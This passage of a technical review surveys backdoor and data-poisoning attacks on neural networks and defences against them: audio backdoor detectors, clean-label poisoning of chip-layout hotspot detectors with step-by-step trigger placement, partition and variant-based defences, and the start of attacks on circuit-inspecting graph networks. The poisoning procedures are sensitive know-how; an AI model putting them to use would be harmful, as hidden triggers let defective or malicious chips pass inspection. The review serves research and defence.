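3. Distort the input in 11 ways, using noise, room echo, echo removal, resampling, low-pass filtering and changes of speed. Record a 1 for each distortion that changes the label and a 0 for each that doesn't.
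4. Compare the three numbers from step 2 and the 11 from step 3 with those of clean recordings. For each list, a one-class support vector machine, which learns what normal examples look like, gives an anomaly score.
5. Rescale the two scores, *s*<sub>mix</sub> and *s*<sub>distort</sub>, to between 0 and 1 and combine them as *βs*<sub>mix</sub> + (1 − *β*)*s*<sub>distort</sub>. The weight *β* favours whichever score varies less among clean recordings. Flag the input if the result is above a threshold.

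A clean recording's label should change often in step 2 and rarely in step 3. A recording whose trigger is an added tone typically keeps its label in step 2, while one whose trigger is room echo loses its label in step 3.

The main test used a speaker-identification model for 251 people from LibriSpeech, with a poisoning rate of 20%, presumably of all training clips. The table gives the detectors' equal error rates, where the two kinds of mistake are missed triggers and false alarms:

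| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Audible tone | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| High-frequency tone | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Environmental sound | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Raised pitch with short signal | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| Emotional tone of voice | 29.7% | 6.8% |
| Audio effects | 19.0% | 8.1% |
| Room echo | 30.2% | 7.5% |
| Average | 13.5% | 4.5% |

STRIP is as good as STEP on added sounds, so STEP's advantage comes from triggers that change the whole recording, and it is due to the distortions. With mixing alone, the error rate was 45% for the emotional-tone trigger and 44% for the room-echo trigger, close to guessing. With distortions alone, it was under 7% for both, but 17% for the audible-tone trigger.

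Three other detectors from image research failed for different reasons. NEO did no better than chance because it covers random 100-millisecond stretches, which can't hide a trigger that fills the recording. SCALE-UP changes the volume and checks whether the prediction changes, but many audio systems first adjust every recording to a standard level, which cancels the volume change. It worked well on a speaker-verification system without this adjustment. TeCo applies increasingly strong corruptions, and for six of the seven triggers it mostly rated clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing its ratings would have helped, but a defender who has never seen a triggered recording wouldn't know to do that.

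STEP's average error rate stayed between 3.6% and 4.4% when Wang, Chen and colleagues changed either the network or the task, and rose to about 11% when they changed both. The error rate was 1.2% against the older attack on speaker verification, which uses one tone per group of voices. The detector also caught every successful trigger among 180 recordings played through a loudspeaker. However, each check takes 26 extra queries, and at an error rate of 4.5%, a bank with 10,000 genuine calls a day would wrongly flag about 450 of them. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more triggers through.

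Wang, Chen and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows about STEP but did not test such an attack. They expect that a trigger strong enough to survive distortion would also dominate mixtures, so step 2 would detect it. Xiong and colleagues' delay trigger provides some indirect support. In a very echoing room it still worked 82% of the time, while clean accuracy fell to 40%, so step 3 might miss it. But it also worked 88% of the time with other speech playing 5 decibels below the speaker's level, which step 2 might well detect.

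### Filtering the sound

The easiest defence is to alter every recording before the model receives it. A low-pass filter removes sound above a chosen frequency, so it can remove a 21 kHz trigger tone, although a recorder sampling at 16 kHz should already have filtered that out. According to Wang, Chen and colleagues, low-pass filtering and resampling can also neutralise a trigger that earlier researchers optimised against a transcription model. Neither method can remove a trigger such as a bark or a siren without also removing speech at the same frequencies.

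Filtering also does little when the trigger is a property of the voice. Huang and colleagues tried removing high frequencies, removing low frequencies and adding a babble of voices. Each step alone left the attack success rate above 96%, and all three together left it at about 95%. For the raised-pitch trigger, a filter can remove the short signal but not the higher pitch, which still works most of the time on its own.

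Yun and colleagues tried deleting some of the frames, the short steps into which the model divides a recording. Deleting 40% of them raised the word error rate on clean speech from 11.4% to 83.2%, and the siren still caused almost total failure.

Xiong and colleagues tested filters against their delay trigger on three speaker-identification networks. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and attack success rate second:

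| Treatment | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% / 99.7% | 99.6% / 98.7% | 99.3% / 94.9% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 10.3% / 91.8% | 10.0% / 78.4% | 55.6% / 96.7% |
| Low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz | 13.6% / 98.9% | 13.4% / 96.8% | 94.1% / 98.2% |
| Random changes of phase | 98.9% / 99.7% | 99.6% / 98.7% | 99.2% / 94.9% |
| Random delay filters | 98.9% / 99.7% | 99.6% / 98.8% | 98.3% / 93.4% |

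The success rates are hard to interpret where clean accuracy fell to about 10%, because the network may also have given the target label to many filtered recordings without the trigger. The low-pass result for RawNet3 is clearer, because the network still recognised 94% of ordinary speakers and the trigger worked 98% of the time. The delay is greatest at 4 kHz, but by the formula for the attacker's filter it is still about 2 milliseconds at 3.4 kHz, which may be enough for the network to recognise. A defender would have to know that filter's settings to reverse the delay exactly.

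## How can a chip-layout checker be backdoored when every label is true?

A chip layout is a drawing of the metal shapes that a factory will print on a silicon wafer. The factory shines light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, a process called optical lithography. On modern chips the shapes are much smaller than the light's wavelength, so the light patterns of neighbouring shapes interfere. A small variation in the process can then join two separate wires or leave a gap in one. A lithographic hotspot is a place in the layout where this is likely to happen, even though the layout obeys the design rules.

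Designers want to find hotspots while they can still change the layout or correct the mask. Simulating the printing is the most accurate method, but it is slow. The software cuts the layout into small clips, calculates the outlines that each would produce, and puts an error marker on any likely defect. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable CNN-Based Lithographic Hotspot Detection Through Error Marker Learning*, measured an average of 3,779 milliseconds per clip for simulation and 1.34 to 4.69 milliseconds for four neural networks. At those speeds, 177,218 clips would take nearly eight days to simulate but less than a quarter of an hour to classify. Software can also compare a layout with a library of known hotspots, which is fast but tends to miss patterns that are not in the library.

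### From a layout to a verdict

In 2020, Liu, Tan and colleagues, in *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, presented what they describe as the first study of data poisoning in computer-aided chip design. They took an open-source circuit, laid it out for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process and trained a convolutional network to find the hotspots:

1. Cut out a square clip 1,110 nanometres wide. The network only has to judge a 195-nanometre square in the middle, but the surrounding shapes affect how that square prints.
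2. Turn the clip into an image of 1,110 by 1,110 pixels, with a 1 for metal and a 0 for empty space.
3. Divide the image into 100 blocks of 111 by 111 pixels and apply a discrete cosine transform to each. Keep the 32 coefficients with the lowest frequencies.
4. Give the resulting 3,200 numbers to the network, which answers "hotspot" or "non-hotspot".

The transform describes a block as a sum of wave patterns. If *b*(*i*, *j*) is the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, counting from 0, then up to a scaling factor each coefficient is

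*C*(*p*, *q*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *b*(*i*, *j*) cos[π(2*i* + 1)*p*/222] cos[π(2*j* + 1)*q*/222]

When *p* and *q* are both 0, the cosines equal 1 and the coefficient measures how much of the block is metal. Coefficients with other low values of *p* and *q* describe the coarse arrangement of the metal. The network never receives the coefficients with high values, which describe fine detail.

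The training labels came from simulation. A clip counted as a hotspot if at least 30% of an error marker's area lay inside the central square. The training set had 72,363 non-hotspots and 104,855 hotspots. Without poisoning, the network correctly classified 95% of the hotspots and 82% of the non-hotspots in a separate validation set.

### A malicious designer

The attacker in this scenario is an employee who draws layouts and wants defects to reach production. The company pools its designers' layouts to train the detector, so the attacker can contribute data but does not control the network's design or training. The creator or host of a public dataset could carry out the same attack.

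The attacker cannot give a clip a false label, because simulation decides the label. This also helps hide the attack, since a company that suspected poisoning and simulated its whole training set again would find every label correct.

The trigger is a small extra piece of metal, and it has to obey four rules:

- Its shape already occurs elsewhere in the layouts, so it looks ordinary.
- It touches no other metal, so the circuit still works as intended.
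- It is at least 65 nanometres from its neighbours, the minimum spacing for this process.
- It does not turn a non-hotspot into a hotspot. The attacker has to check this by simulation, because any added metal affects how the shapes around it print.

An outsider can also try to hide hotspots from an honestly trained network. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?*, imagined a vendor who sells a ready-made layout and wants to conceal its poor quality. They added assist features, small shapes that designers normally use to help neighbouring shapes print properly. The additions changed 0.5% of the layout's area on average and fooled the detector up to 99.7% of the time. When Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022) repeated the attack in *The Dark Side*, it succeeded only 17.1% of the time, so the result seems to depend heavily on the setup. The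 additions are adversarial examples, so the vendor must compute new ones for every layout, using either the network's weights or its confidence scores.

### Choosing and checking the poisoned clips

In a longer follow-up, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD*, describe how the attacker prepares the clips:

1. Look through the metal shapes in the non-hotspot clips and pick two of the smallest, such as a cross and a square.
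2. Slide one of these shapes across 100 clips in fixed steps, and run a design rule check at each position.
3. Choose the position at which the largest number of clips pass.
4. Add the shape at that position to every non-hotspot clip.
5. Run the design rule check and the simulation on all the altered clips. Keep those that obey the rules and are still non-hotspots.

Of the 72,363 non-hotspot clips in the training set, 7,586 (10.5%) remained. Producing and checking a poisoned clip took about 0.9 seconds, so the 7,586 successful ones needed just under two hours of computing. The researchers added them to the training set and kept the originals, which gave a poisoning rate of 4.3% relative to all the clean clips. The second shape fitted into slightly more clips, roughly 8,000, for a rate of about 4.5%.

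The trigger is equally hard to place in hotspots. In the validation set, it could legally fit at that position in only 13,888 of 145,489 hotspots, or 9.5%. The attack success rate covers only those, so a rate of 97% means the attacker could hide about 13,500 hotspots. An attacker who draws the layout could leave room for the trigger from the start, which might raise the share considerably, but Liu and colleagues did not try this.

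### Why true labels are enough

As with yellow squares on correctly labelled speed-limit signs, the network learns to treat the trigger as evidence for the only class that contains it. A simplified model shows why this evidence can become strong enough to override everything else. Let *s* be the evidence for "non-hotspot" from a clip's genuine features, and let *w* be the weight that the network gives to the trigger. For a clip with the trigger, the network's probability of "non-hotspot" is

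*P* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*s* + *w*)</sup>)

The training loss for a poisoned clip is −log *P*, and its slope with respect to *w* is −(1 − *P*), which is always negative, so each poisoned clip raises *w*. A hotspot with the trigger would lower *w*, but the training data contains none. Suppose a hotspot has *s* = −3, so the model gives it a 5% probability of being a non-hotspot. If *w* has reached 6, adding the trigger raises that probability to 95%.

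The model also shows why clean-label poisoning usually takes more samples. With dirty-label poisoning, the attacker could add the trigger to that same hotspot and label it "non-hotspot", which would give a push on *w* of 0.95 at the start, when *w* is 0. An easy non-hotspot with *s* = 3 and a true label gives a push of only 0.05, because the network already classifies it correctly. But the clean network misclassified 18% of non-hotspots, so if the poisoned clips were about as difficult as the rest, over a thousand of them gave a strong push.

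The trigger is also a consistent feature for the network to learn. It always lies in empty space at the same position, so the resulting image is the sum of the original clip and the trigger. Because the cosine transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, the trigger changes the same coefficients by the same amounts in every clip.

The experiments support this explanation. The backdoored network correctly classified 100% of non-hotspots with the trigger, compared with 82% for the clean network on ordinary non-hotspots. Liu and colleagues conclude that the backdoored network had learned the trigger as a "shortcut" and gave it more weight than the genuine features.

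In the follow-up, they plotted the activity of the layer just before the output using t-SNE, a method that places clips with similar activity close together on a flat map. In the clean network, hotspots with the trigger overlapped with ordinary hotspots, and likewise for non-hotspots. In the backdoored network, clips with the trigger barely overlapped with ordinary clips. Even hotspots with the trigger lay closer to ordinary non-hotspots than to ordinary hotspots. Distances between groups on a t-SNE map can be misleading, so the separation between clips with and without the trigger is better evidence than the groups' exact positions.

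The same method applied to the network's input did not separate the poisoned clips from the clean ones. The trigger's contribution is constant but small compared with the differences between layouts. Someone who inspected the training data this way would probably miss the poisoning.

Hotspot detectors may rely on the wrong features even without an attacker. Sun and colleagues found that a detector that also uses cosine coefficients often based its classification on corners or edges of the clip, where there was no defect. They suggest that the transform discards some of the spatial information detectors need.

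### How well the attack worked

The follow-up compared the original nine-layer network with a 13-layer one, which received 36 coefficients per block instead of 32. With no poisoning, both found 95% of hotspots, but the larger network was six percentage points better on non-hotspots. These are the results with the full set of poisoned clips:

| Network | Trigger in training | Hotspots with the trigger classified as non-hotspots |
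|---|---|---|
| Smaller | first shape | 97% |
| Smaller | second shape | 96% |
| Larger | first shape | 100% |
| Larger | second shape | 100% |
| Larger | both shapes | up to 99% with either |

The backdoor did not reduce accuracy on clean clips. The smaller network found as many ordinary hotspots as its clean version, and its accuracy on ordinary non-hotspots was two percentage points higher, possibly because the poisoned clips gave it more examples of that class. A company comparing the two networks would, if anything, prefer the backdoored one.

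Liu and colleagues suggest that networks with more capacity are also easier to backdoor. The difference between 97% and 100% fits this idea, but a comparison of two networks is weak evidence.

To find out how little poisoning was enough, they trained the larger network on random selections of the poisoned clips. The percentages in the next table are relative to the 177,218 clean training clips, and the clip counts follow from them:

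| Poisoning rate | Poisoned clips | Effect on hotspots with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 89 | almost none |
| 0.1% | 177 | verdicts begin to shift with the second shape |
| 0.3% | 532 | verdicts begin to shift with the first shape |
| 3% | 5,317 | about 100% classified as non-hotspots |

In the first row, the network was trained on only 89 poisoned clips and still classified most hotspots with the trigger correctly. This suggests that the high success rates come from the poisoning, not from the shape itself.

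A few hundred poisoned layout clips can start to change the network's behaviour, but reliable control took thousands. Dirty-label attacks on speech often needed fewer than 200 poisoned audio clips. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that earlier clean-label attacks on images with a simple fixed trigger were much less effective when the attacker could poison only a little data. The hotspot attack's trigger is also simple and not optimised against a network, so its need for thousands of clips is consistent with that finding.

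The attack also worked on three other kinds of network, all poisoned with the first shape: a residual network, in which some connections skip layers; a sparse network, with an eighth, a quarter or half of its weights fixed at zero; and a binarised network, whose weights and activations can take only two values. All of them misclassified about 100% of hotspots with the trigger, although the binarised network was less accurate on clean layouts. The binarised network's input was a reduced image of the clip, so the attack does not depend on the cosine transform.

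### What the attacker needs

A single designer might struggle to supply enough poisoned clips. Only 10.5% of the non-hotspots could take the trigger, so an attacker who needs 5,317 poisoned clips would have to start with about 50,700 non-hotspots, or 70% of those in the training set. A designer who had drawn a third of the non-hotspots could poison about 2,500 clips, a rate of 1.4%, which is enough to have some effect but perhaps not for reliable control. The experiment therefore best fits an attacker who supplies most of the data, or one who deliberately draws layouts with room for the trigger.

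The exact threshold is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe their figures as a trend because they trained only one network at each poisoning rate, and training is partly random. The threshold may depend on the mix of clips too. Hotspots made up 59% of their training set, but Sun and colleagues note that hotspots are usually the minority. In a set with mostly non-hotspots, the same 5,317 clips would be a smaller share of their class, which might make the trigger harder to learn.

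The trigger was always at the same position in the clip, and the researchers left other positions and sizes for later work. Relying on a fixed position could be a serious obstacle in practice, because the detection software determines where the layout is cut. If it cuts 100 nanometres to the left of where the attacker expects, the trigger appears in a different part of the clip. An attacker inside the company may be more likely than an outside accomplice to know how the software divides a layout.

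All the clips came from one 45-nanometre dataset. The researchers could not use the better-known collections because they lack the simulation settings needed to check whether a clip keeps its true class once the trigger is added. Xie and colleagues warn that chip designs differ so much that a model trained on old 40-nanometre circuits cannot be expected to do very well on new 5-nanometre ones. The attack may be just as sensitive to such differences. A smaller process has different spacing rules and optical effects, so the share of clips with room for a trigger could be much higher or lower than one in ten.

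A successful attack also doesn't necessarily ruin any chips. If the company simulates the finished layout before manufacturing, it will find the hidden hotspots, and the attack will have caused delays and redesign work. The danger is greatest for a company that trusts the network enough to skip that simulation.

### Newer detectors and other layout tasks

Most of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Kang Liu is the first author of all four papers that Sun and colleagues cite on the security of hotspot detectors, and is also one of Sun's co-authors. Three of those papers report the attacks described above, and the fourth proposes a defence. An independent replication on another dataset would make the results much more convincing.

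The poisoning experiments did not cover two newer types of hotspot detector. *Location is All You Need* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one that uses only the locations of the shapes. *Lithography Hotspot Detection for Complex Non-Manhattan Layouts via Graph Neural Network* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the image with a graph, partly because image networks are inefficient, and handles layouts whose edges are not all horizontal or vertical. An extra piece of metal would still add to a list of locations or a graph, so the attack could plausibly work on these detectors too, but the poisoning rate it would need is unknown.

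Neural networks also predict other properties of a layout, such as congestion, which occurs where too many wires need the same space. Xie and colleagues made small changes to the input of a congestion model, and its predictions became almost meaningless, though the changes were easier to see than those in attacks on ordinary photographs. *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors* (2024) describes changes that keep the layout valid and don't alter the wires' overall routes, but cause large errors in the predicted congestion. Both studies changed the input to a model after training, so neither is a backdoor attack. *PoisonedGNN* (2023) describes a backdoor attack on a chip-design tool, but that tool inspects circuits instead of layouts.

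Xie and colleagues think outsiders would find it harder to tamper with a congestion model's input than a hotspot detector's, because the congestion model is used deep inside a company's design process. A hotspot detector often checks layouts that the company bought from someone else. Poisoning could become easier if several companies train a model together. Each would train on its own confidential layouts and send only the updated model to a central server, so a dishonest participant could poison its own data without the others seeing it.

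## How can a design team protect a layout checker from its own data?

Simulating the training clips again won't reveal the poisoning, because every label is correct. A company can't remove the malicious designer's clips if it doesn't know who that designer is. All its data comes from the same pool of designers, so it has no dataset that is certain to be clean. Xie and colleagues consider models that a company trains and uses in-house much less vulnerable to attack than models from an outside provider, but keeping the work in-house offers little protection against an attacker who works there.

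### Trying the defences from image research

In *Bias Busters*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2021) considered three defences developed for images and tested one of them, Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that moves every input into a given class. Neural Cleanse works on pixels, but the hotspot detector receives cosine coefficients, so they first had to add the cosine transform to the network as an extra layer. The patch it found looked little like the real trigger.

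This is unsurprising, because the search could change pixels in ways that no layout allows. An adapted version would have to follow three rules:

- It can add metal but not remove it, so a pixel can change from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0.
- New metal has to keep the minimum distance from existing shapes.
- Pixels have to change together, in blocks that form a valid metal shape.

Liu and colleagues left this adaptation to later work. It could be difficult, because Neural Cleanse looks for one patch that works on nearly every input, and the trigger in their earlier experiments fitted legally into only about a tenth of the clips.

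Neural Cleanse would not flag a backdoor even if it reconstructed the trigger perfectly. The method compares the size of each label's patch with the median over all labels and flags anomaly scores above 2. A hotspot detector has only two labels, so both patch sizes are equally far from the median. Each label therefore scores 1/1.4826, or 0.67, under the method's formula, however small one of the patches is. Xie and colleagues note that many defences designed for classifiers with more classes don't apply to chip design, because most predictive models there choose between two classes or predict a number.

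Liu and colleagues rejected the other two defences without testing them, because both require clean data and the company has none that it can trust. Fine-pruning uses clean data to show which neurons are dormant. NNoculation, a method from 2020, retrains the network on randomly perturbed clean data and then uses a second network to reconstruct the trigger. The random perturbations would also probably break a layout's design rules or change whether the clip is a hotspot.

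The objection to fine-pruning may be too strict. Fine-pruning might work if a company asked a few trusted people to draw a small set of layouts for the purpose. But a chip designer could not simply adopt a method from image research, where *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) notes that there is still no universal defence.

### Splitting the data by contributor

In *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD*, Liu and colleagues proposed a defence for companies that keep a record of who drew each clip:

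1. Divide the training clips into an odd number of equal parts, keeping each contributor's clips together.
2. Train a separate detector on each part.
3. Show every new clip to all the detectors and accept the majority's answer.

They tested this with data for three imaginary design teams, one of which had a malicious member. The poisoning rate was above 3% relative to the clean clips, enough to give an attack success rate of about 100% against a single detector trained on everything. The majority vote reduced it considerably:

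| Network | Trigger in training | Attack success rate with majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | first shape | 13% |
| Smaller | second shape | 15% |
| Larger | first shape | 7% |
| Larger | second shape | 10% |
| Larger | both shapes | 9% with the first, 12% with the second |

In the first of these tests, the detector trained on the malicious team's data misclassified 4,303 of 4,347 hotspots with the trigger, or 99%, but the other two usually outvoted it. The three detectors together still found 95% of ordinary hotspots. Training took about as long as before, because each detector needed about 15 seconds per pass through its part of the data, compared with 45 seconds for the whole set.

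The attacks that still succeeded probably did so because the clean detectors made ordinary mistakes. Once the backdoored detector has labeled a hotspot "non-hotspot", a mistake by either of the others is enough to hide it. If two clean detectors each miss 5% of hotspots, the share missed by at least one of them is between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they miss the same ones. The success rates above 10% suggest that the clean detectors did slightly worse on clips with the trigger than on ordinary ones.

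The defence depends on knowing where the clips came from. If the company shuffled the clips before dividing them, each part would have about the same poisoning rate as the whole set, and all three detectors would probably learn the backdoor. Liu and colleagues concede that they don't know whether companies keep records of where their clips came from.

A more general method, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), doesn't need this information. It assigns each sample to a part with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the sample's content into a number. Each poisoned sample is in only one part and can change at most one vote, so the poisoned samples provably can't change the result if the majority is large enough. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this guarantee extends to backdoor attacks only if the trigger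 has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

Methods of this kind also assume that poisoned samples make up a small share of the dataset, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). The layout attack in *Bias Busters* adds far too many, with 2,194 poisoned clips alongside 20,000 clean ones. To guarantee a correct answer even if every poisoned clip changed a different vote, the company would need at least 4,389 detectors that all agreed before the poisoning, each trained on about five clips. Splitting by contributor gives no such guarantee, but thousands of poisoned clips from one team can then change only one vote.

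The vote also works only if malicious contributors control a minority of the parts. A vote among three detectors can tolerate one backdoored detector, and a vote among five can tolerate two. Two insiders in different teams could defeat a three-way vote by using the same trigger, or by putting both their triggers into the same layout. Dividing the data into more parts would make this harder but leave each detector with less training data. Liu and colleagues did not test more than one insider or settle how many parts a company with hundreds of designers should use.

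A majority vote might suit several companies that want to pool their detectors without sharing confidential layouts. Each could train a detector on its own layouts, so the data would already be divided by contributor. But a company with unusual designs might be outvoted on the layouts that its own detector classifies best.

### Turning poisoned clips into hotspots

Small changes to a layout can alter its true class, which is one reason Liu and colleagues rejected random noise and also the basis of their own defence in *Bias Busters*. The backdoor forms because the trigger appears only in non-hotspots. Moving the edge of a metal shape by a few nanometres can determine whether the shape prints properly, so if the company makes enough slightly different copies of a poisoned clip, a few will be hotspots. These hotspots still contain the trigger, and the network learns from them that the trigger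 is not reliable evidence for "non-hotspot".

The method adapts an earlier one for making detectors more accurate, which reduced prediction error by 56.8% by adding 200 variants of each known hotspot to the training data. Liu and colleagues apply it to both classes:

1. Take a training clip and select every metal shape that reaches into the central square, where the detector looks for defects, plus a few random shapes from the rest of the clip.
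2. Move a fixed number of randomly chosen edges on each selected shape inwards or outwards. Draw the distances from a probability distribution based on knowledge of the manufacturing process.
3. Repeat this until there are enough variants of the clip, and discard those that fail the design rule check.
4. Simulate the remaining variants to find their true labels.
5. Keep all valid variants of hotspots. For variants of non-hotspots, keep only those that have become hotspots.

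The last rule prevents non-hotspots from swamping the training set. It also prevents the defence from helping the attacker, since the other variants of a poisoned clip would add more non-hotspots that contain the trigger. The company doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like or which clips contain it.

With 500 variants per training clip, the method generated roughly 1.1 million variants from the 2,194 poisoned clips. Only 1,285 of these, about 0.12%, were hotspots with the trigger, but they were enough to cut the attack success rate from 81% to 3% on the smaller network and from 84% to 1% on the larger one. Both rates are below the roughly 10% of ordinary hotspots that clean networks had missed, so the trigger no longer gave the attacker any advantage. Accuracy on ordinary non-hotspots rose by 6 percentage points on the smaller network and 11 on the larger one.

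The test set contained only 106 hotspots with the trigger, so the final success rates of 3% and 1% correspond to about three clips and one. Liu and colleagues also trained only one network for each setting. The overall fall in success rate is far too large to be a coincidence, but the difference between 3% and 1% means very little.

### How much protection a few variants buy

Generating and simulating a variant took an average of 893.58 milliseconds. The training set had 22,194 clips including the poisoned ones, so 500 variants of each would take

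22,194 × 500 × 0.89358 s ≈ 9.9 million s ≈ 115 days

on a single processor thread. This is an upper estimate, because variants that fail the design rule check don't need simulation. Liu and colleagues give a much lower figure of 446,790 seconds, or about five days, for roughly 500,000 clips. They seem to have counted only the variants that they kept, although the company has to simulate a non-hotspot variant before it knows that it can discard it.

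Fewer variants are much cheaper and still provide most of the protection:

| Variants per training clip | Variants generated | Time on one thread (upper estimate) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 81% on the smaller network, 84% on the larger |
| 3 | 66,582 | 17 hours | about 68% on the smaller, 38% on the larger |
| 25 | 554,850 | 5.7 days | 5% on the larger |
| 50 | 1,109,700 | 11.5 days | 8% on the smaller |
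| 500 | 11,097,000 | 115 days | 3% on the smaller, 1% on the larger |

The simulations are independent, so 100 threads could finish even the largest job in just over a day. But the company bought the detector to avoid simulation, and fifty variants per clip require up to 1.1 million simulations before the detector checks its first layout. That is worthwhile only if the detector will later check many more than 1.1 million clips.

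At the rate observed with 500 variants, three variants per clip would produce only about eight hotspots with the trigger. The simplified model of the attack, in which *s* is the evidence for "non-hotspot" from a clip's genuine features and *w* is the weight of the trigger, shows how so few could matter. Once *w* has reached 6, an easy poisoned non-hotspot with *s* = 3 raises *w* with a push of only 0.0001, because the network already gives the correct answer a probability of almost 1. A hotspot with the trigger and *s* = −3 lowers *w* with a push of 0.95, because the network gives the wrong answer a high probability.

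With 2,194 such non-hotspots and eight such hotspots, the pushes balance when *w* is about 3.2. The model then gives a hotspot with the trigger a 55% probability of being a non-hotspot, down from 95%. The values of *s* are invented, so these probabilities resemble the measured success rates of 68% and 38% partly by luck.

The hotspots with the trigger may not explain all of the defence's success, because the method also adds many variants of ordinary hotspots. These could make the network better at recognising genuine defects and less dependent on the trigger. Training a network on all the variants except the hotspots with the trigger would separate the two effects, but Liu and colleagues do not report such a test.

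### Why the attack was weaker to begin with

Without any defence, the same kind of attack had succeeded 96% to 100% of the time in *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD*, compared with 81% and 84% in *Bias Busters*. Both studies used a 45-nanometre process and the same two basic network designs, but the datasets were very different:

| | *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD* | *Bias Busters* |
|---|---|---|
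| Clean non-hotspots | 72,363 | 19,050 |
| Clean hotspots | 104,855 | 950 |
| Poisoned non-hotspots (first shape in the earlier study) | 7,586 | 2,194 |
| Poisoning rate relative to all clean clips | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| Poisoned share of all non-hotspots | 9.5% | 10.3% |

The weaker attack therefore had the higher poisoning rate, and both attacks poisoned about the same share of non-hotspots. The attack may have been weaker because the network was trained on fewer poisoned clips. The training method in *Bias Busters* could also have weakened it. To compensate for the shortage of hotspots, Liu and colleagues gave errors on hotspots extra weight, so the poisoned clips, which are all non-hotspots, had relatively less influence. The earlier study gives the first explanation some support, since the attack on the larger network weakened when Liu and colleagues reduced only the number of poisoned clips.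 Neither study tested the effect of the extra weight separately. The small test set can't account for the whole gap, since the margin of error for 106 clips is about seven percentage points.

### Smarter attackers and newer chips

An attacker who expects this defence could generate variants of each poisoned clip in advance and submit only the clips whose variants all stay non-hotspots. Liu and colleagues did not test this. It would take a lot of simulation and might weaken the backdoor, because clips that are safely non-hotspots are probably easy to classify, so training on them would add little weight to the trigger. The attacker might need many more poisoned clips as a result.

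The defence also needs layouts that it can vary without breaking the design rules. Some advanced processes that print with deep ultraviolet light require shapes to run in one direction and align with a grid, which leaves fewer variants. Liu and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a shorter wavelength and allows looser rules. They cite experiments on a 7-nanometre extreme ultraviolet process in which small variations stayed within the rules, but those experiments aimed to improve accuracy and did not involve a backdoor.

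## How can a network that inspects circuits be taught to overlook a malicious one?

A hotspot detector looks for accidental printing defects, but other networks check a circuit's logic for malicious changes before the layout is drawn. Such a change, called a hardware Trojan, might leak a secret key or disable the chip when some rare condition occurs. Chip companies buy many of their circuit blocks from outside suppliers, and a supplier could hide a Trojan in one. Engineers also call the rare condition a trigger, but it activates the Trojan in the finished chip, whereas a backdoor's trigger activates a fault in the network that inspects the design.

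### From code to graph

Engineers describe circuits in a language such as Verilog, usually at register-transfer level (RTL), the level of registers and the logic between them. Software later translates this code into a gate-level netlist, a list of individual gates and wires. Yasaei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks*, describe a detector that works on either form. Its RTL version, known as GNN4TJ, has five steps:

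1. Parse the code into a data flow graph. The nodes are signals, constants and operations such as AND or XOR, and an edge joins two nodes if one depends on the other. The graph runs from the circuit's outputs back to its inputs.
2. Give each node a vector that records its type.
3. Update each node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours, and do this twice.
4. Score the nodes, keep the top 80%, and take the largest value in each position of their vectors. The result is a single vector for the whole circuit, called its embedding.
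5. Pass the embedding to a small classifier, which answers "infected" or "Trojan-free".

Step 3 is what makes this a graph neural network. The new vector of node *v* is

*h*′<sub>*v*</sub> = σ( Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *h*<sub>*u*</sub> *W* / √(*d*<sub>*u*</sub> *d*<sub>*v*</sub>) )

The sum covers *v* and its neighbours, and *d* is a node's number of neighbours plus one. *W* is a matrix of trained weights, and σ is a simple function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The network uses the same *W* at every node, so it can process circuits of any size. After two rounds, each vector reflects everything within two edges of its node.

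Yasaei and colleagues tested the detector on 132 RTL designs, 85 of them infected. They held back every version of one base circuit, trained on the rest, and repeated this for each base circuit. The detector found 97% of the infected designs, and 92% of the designs it flagged were infected. On netlists, which have much larger graphs, a modified version found 84%.

*GNN4IP* (Yasaei, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes a related tool for detecting stolen designs. It calculates an embedding for each of two circuits and reports piracy if their cosine similarity *s* is above a threshold. Training minimises 1 − *s* for two versions of the same design and max(0, *s* − 0.5) for two different designs. Two differently written versions of one processor scored 0.99, an encryption circuit and a serial-port controller scored −0.52, and a processor and its arithmetic unit scored about 0.5. The tool classified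 97% of RTL pairs and 95% of netlist pairs correctly.

### Why a random trigger breaks a circuit

Earlier backdoor attacks on graph networks used a random subgraph as the trigger. The attacker picked some nodes and connected each pair with a fixed probability. This works for a social network because any two people might know each other.

In *PoisonedGNN*, Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues added random edges to the graph of c17, a standard test circuit with only six gates, and the altered graph no longer described a working circuit. A random edge can connect the outputs of two gates to the same wire, which has no definite value if one gate outputs 0 and the other 1. It can also give a gate too many inputs. Even if the altered circuit were valid, it would probably compute something else, and a dishonest supplier needs the product to work.

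The attacker therefore has to add a real sub-circuit to the design and let the parser turn it into a subgraph. The sub-circuit must not change what the design does. It must also pass two coverage tests that engineers run in simulation, because Trojans hide in rarely active logic, which makes such logic suspicious. Toggle coverage is the share of a signal's bits that switch between 0 and 1, and statement coverage shows whether the simulation executes every line of code.

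Adding a constant to a number and then subtracting it leaves the number unchanged, but in one example only one bit in eight toggled. Alrahis and colleagues instead inverted every bit an even number of times. Inverting a bit *b* means combining it with 1 by exclusive or (XOR), and

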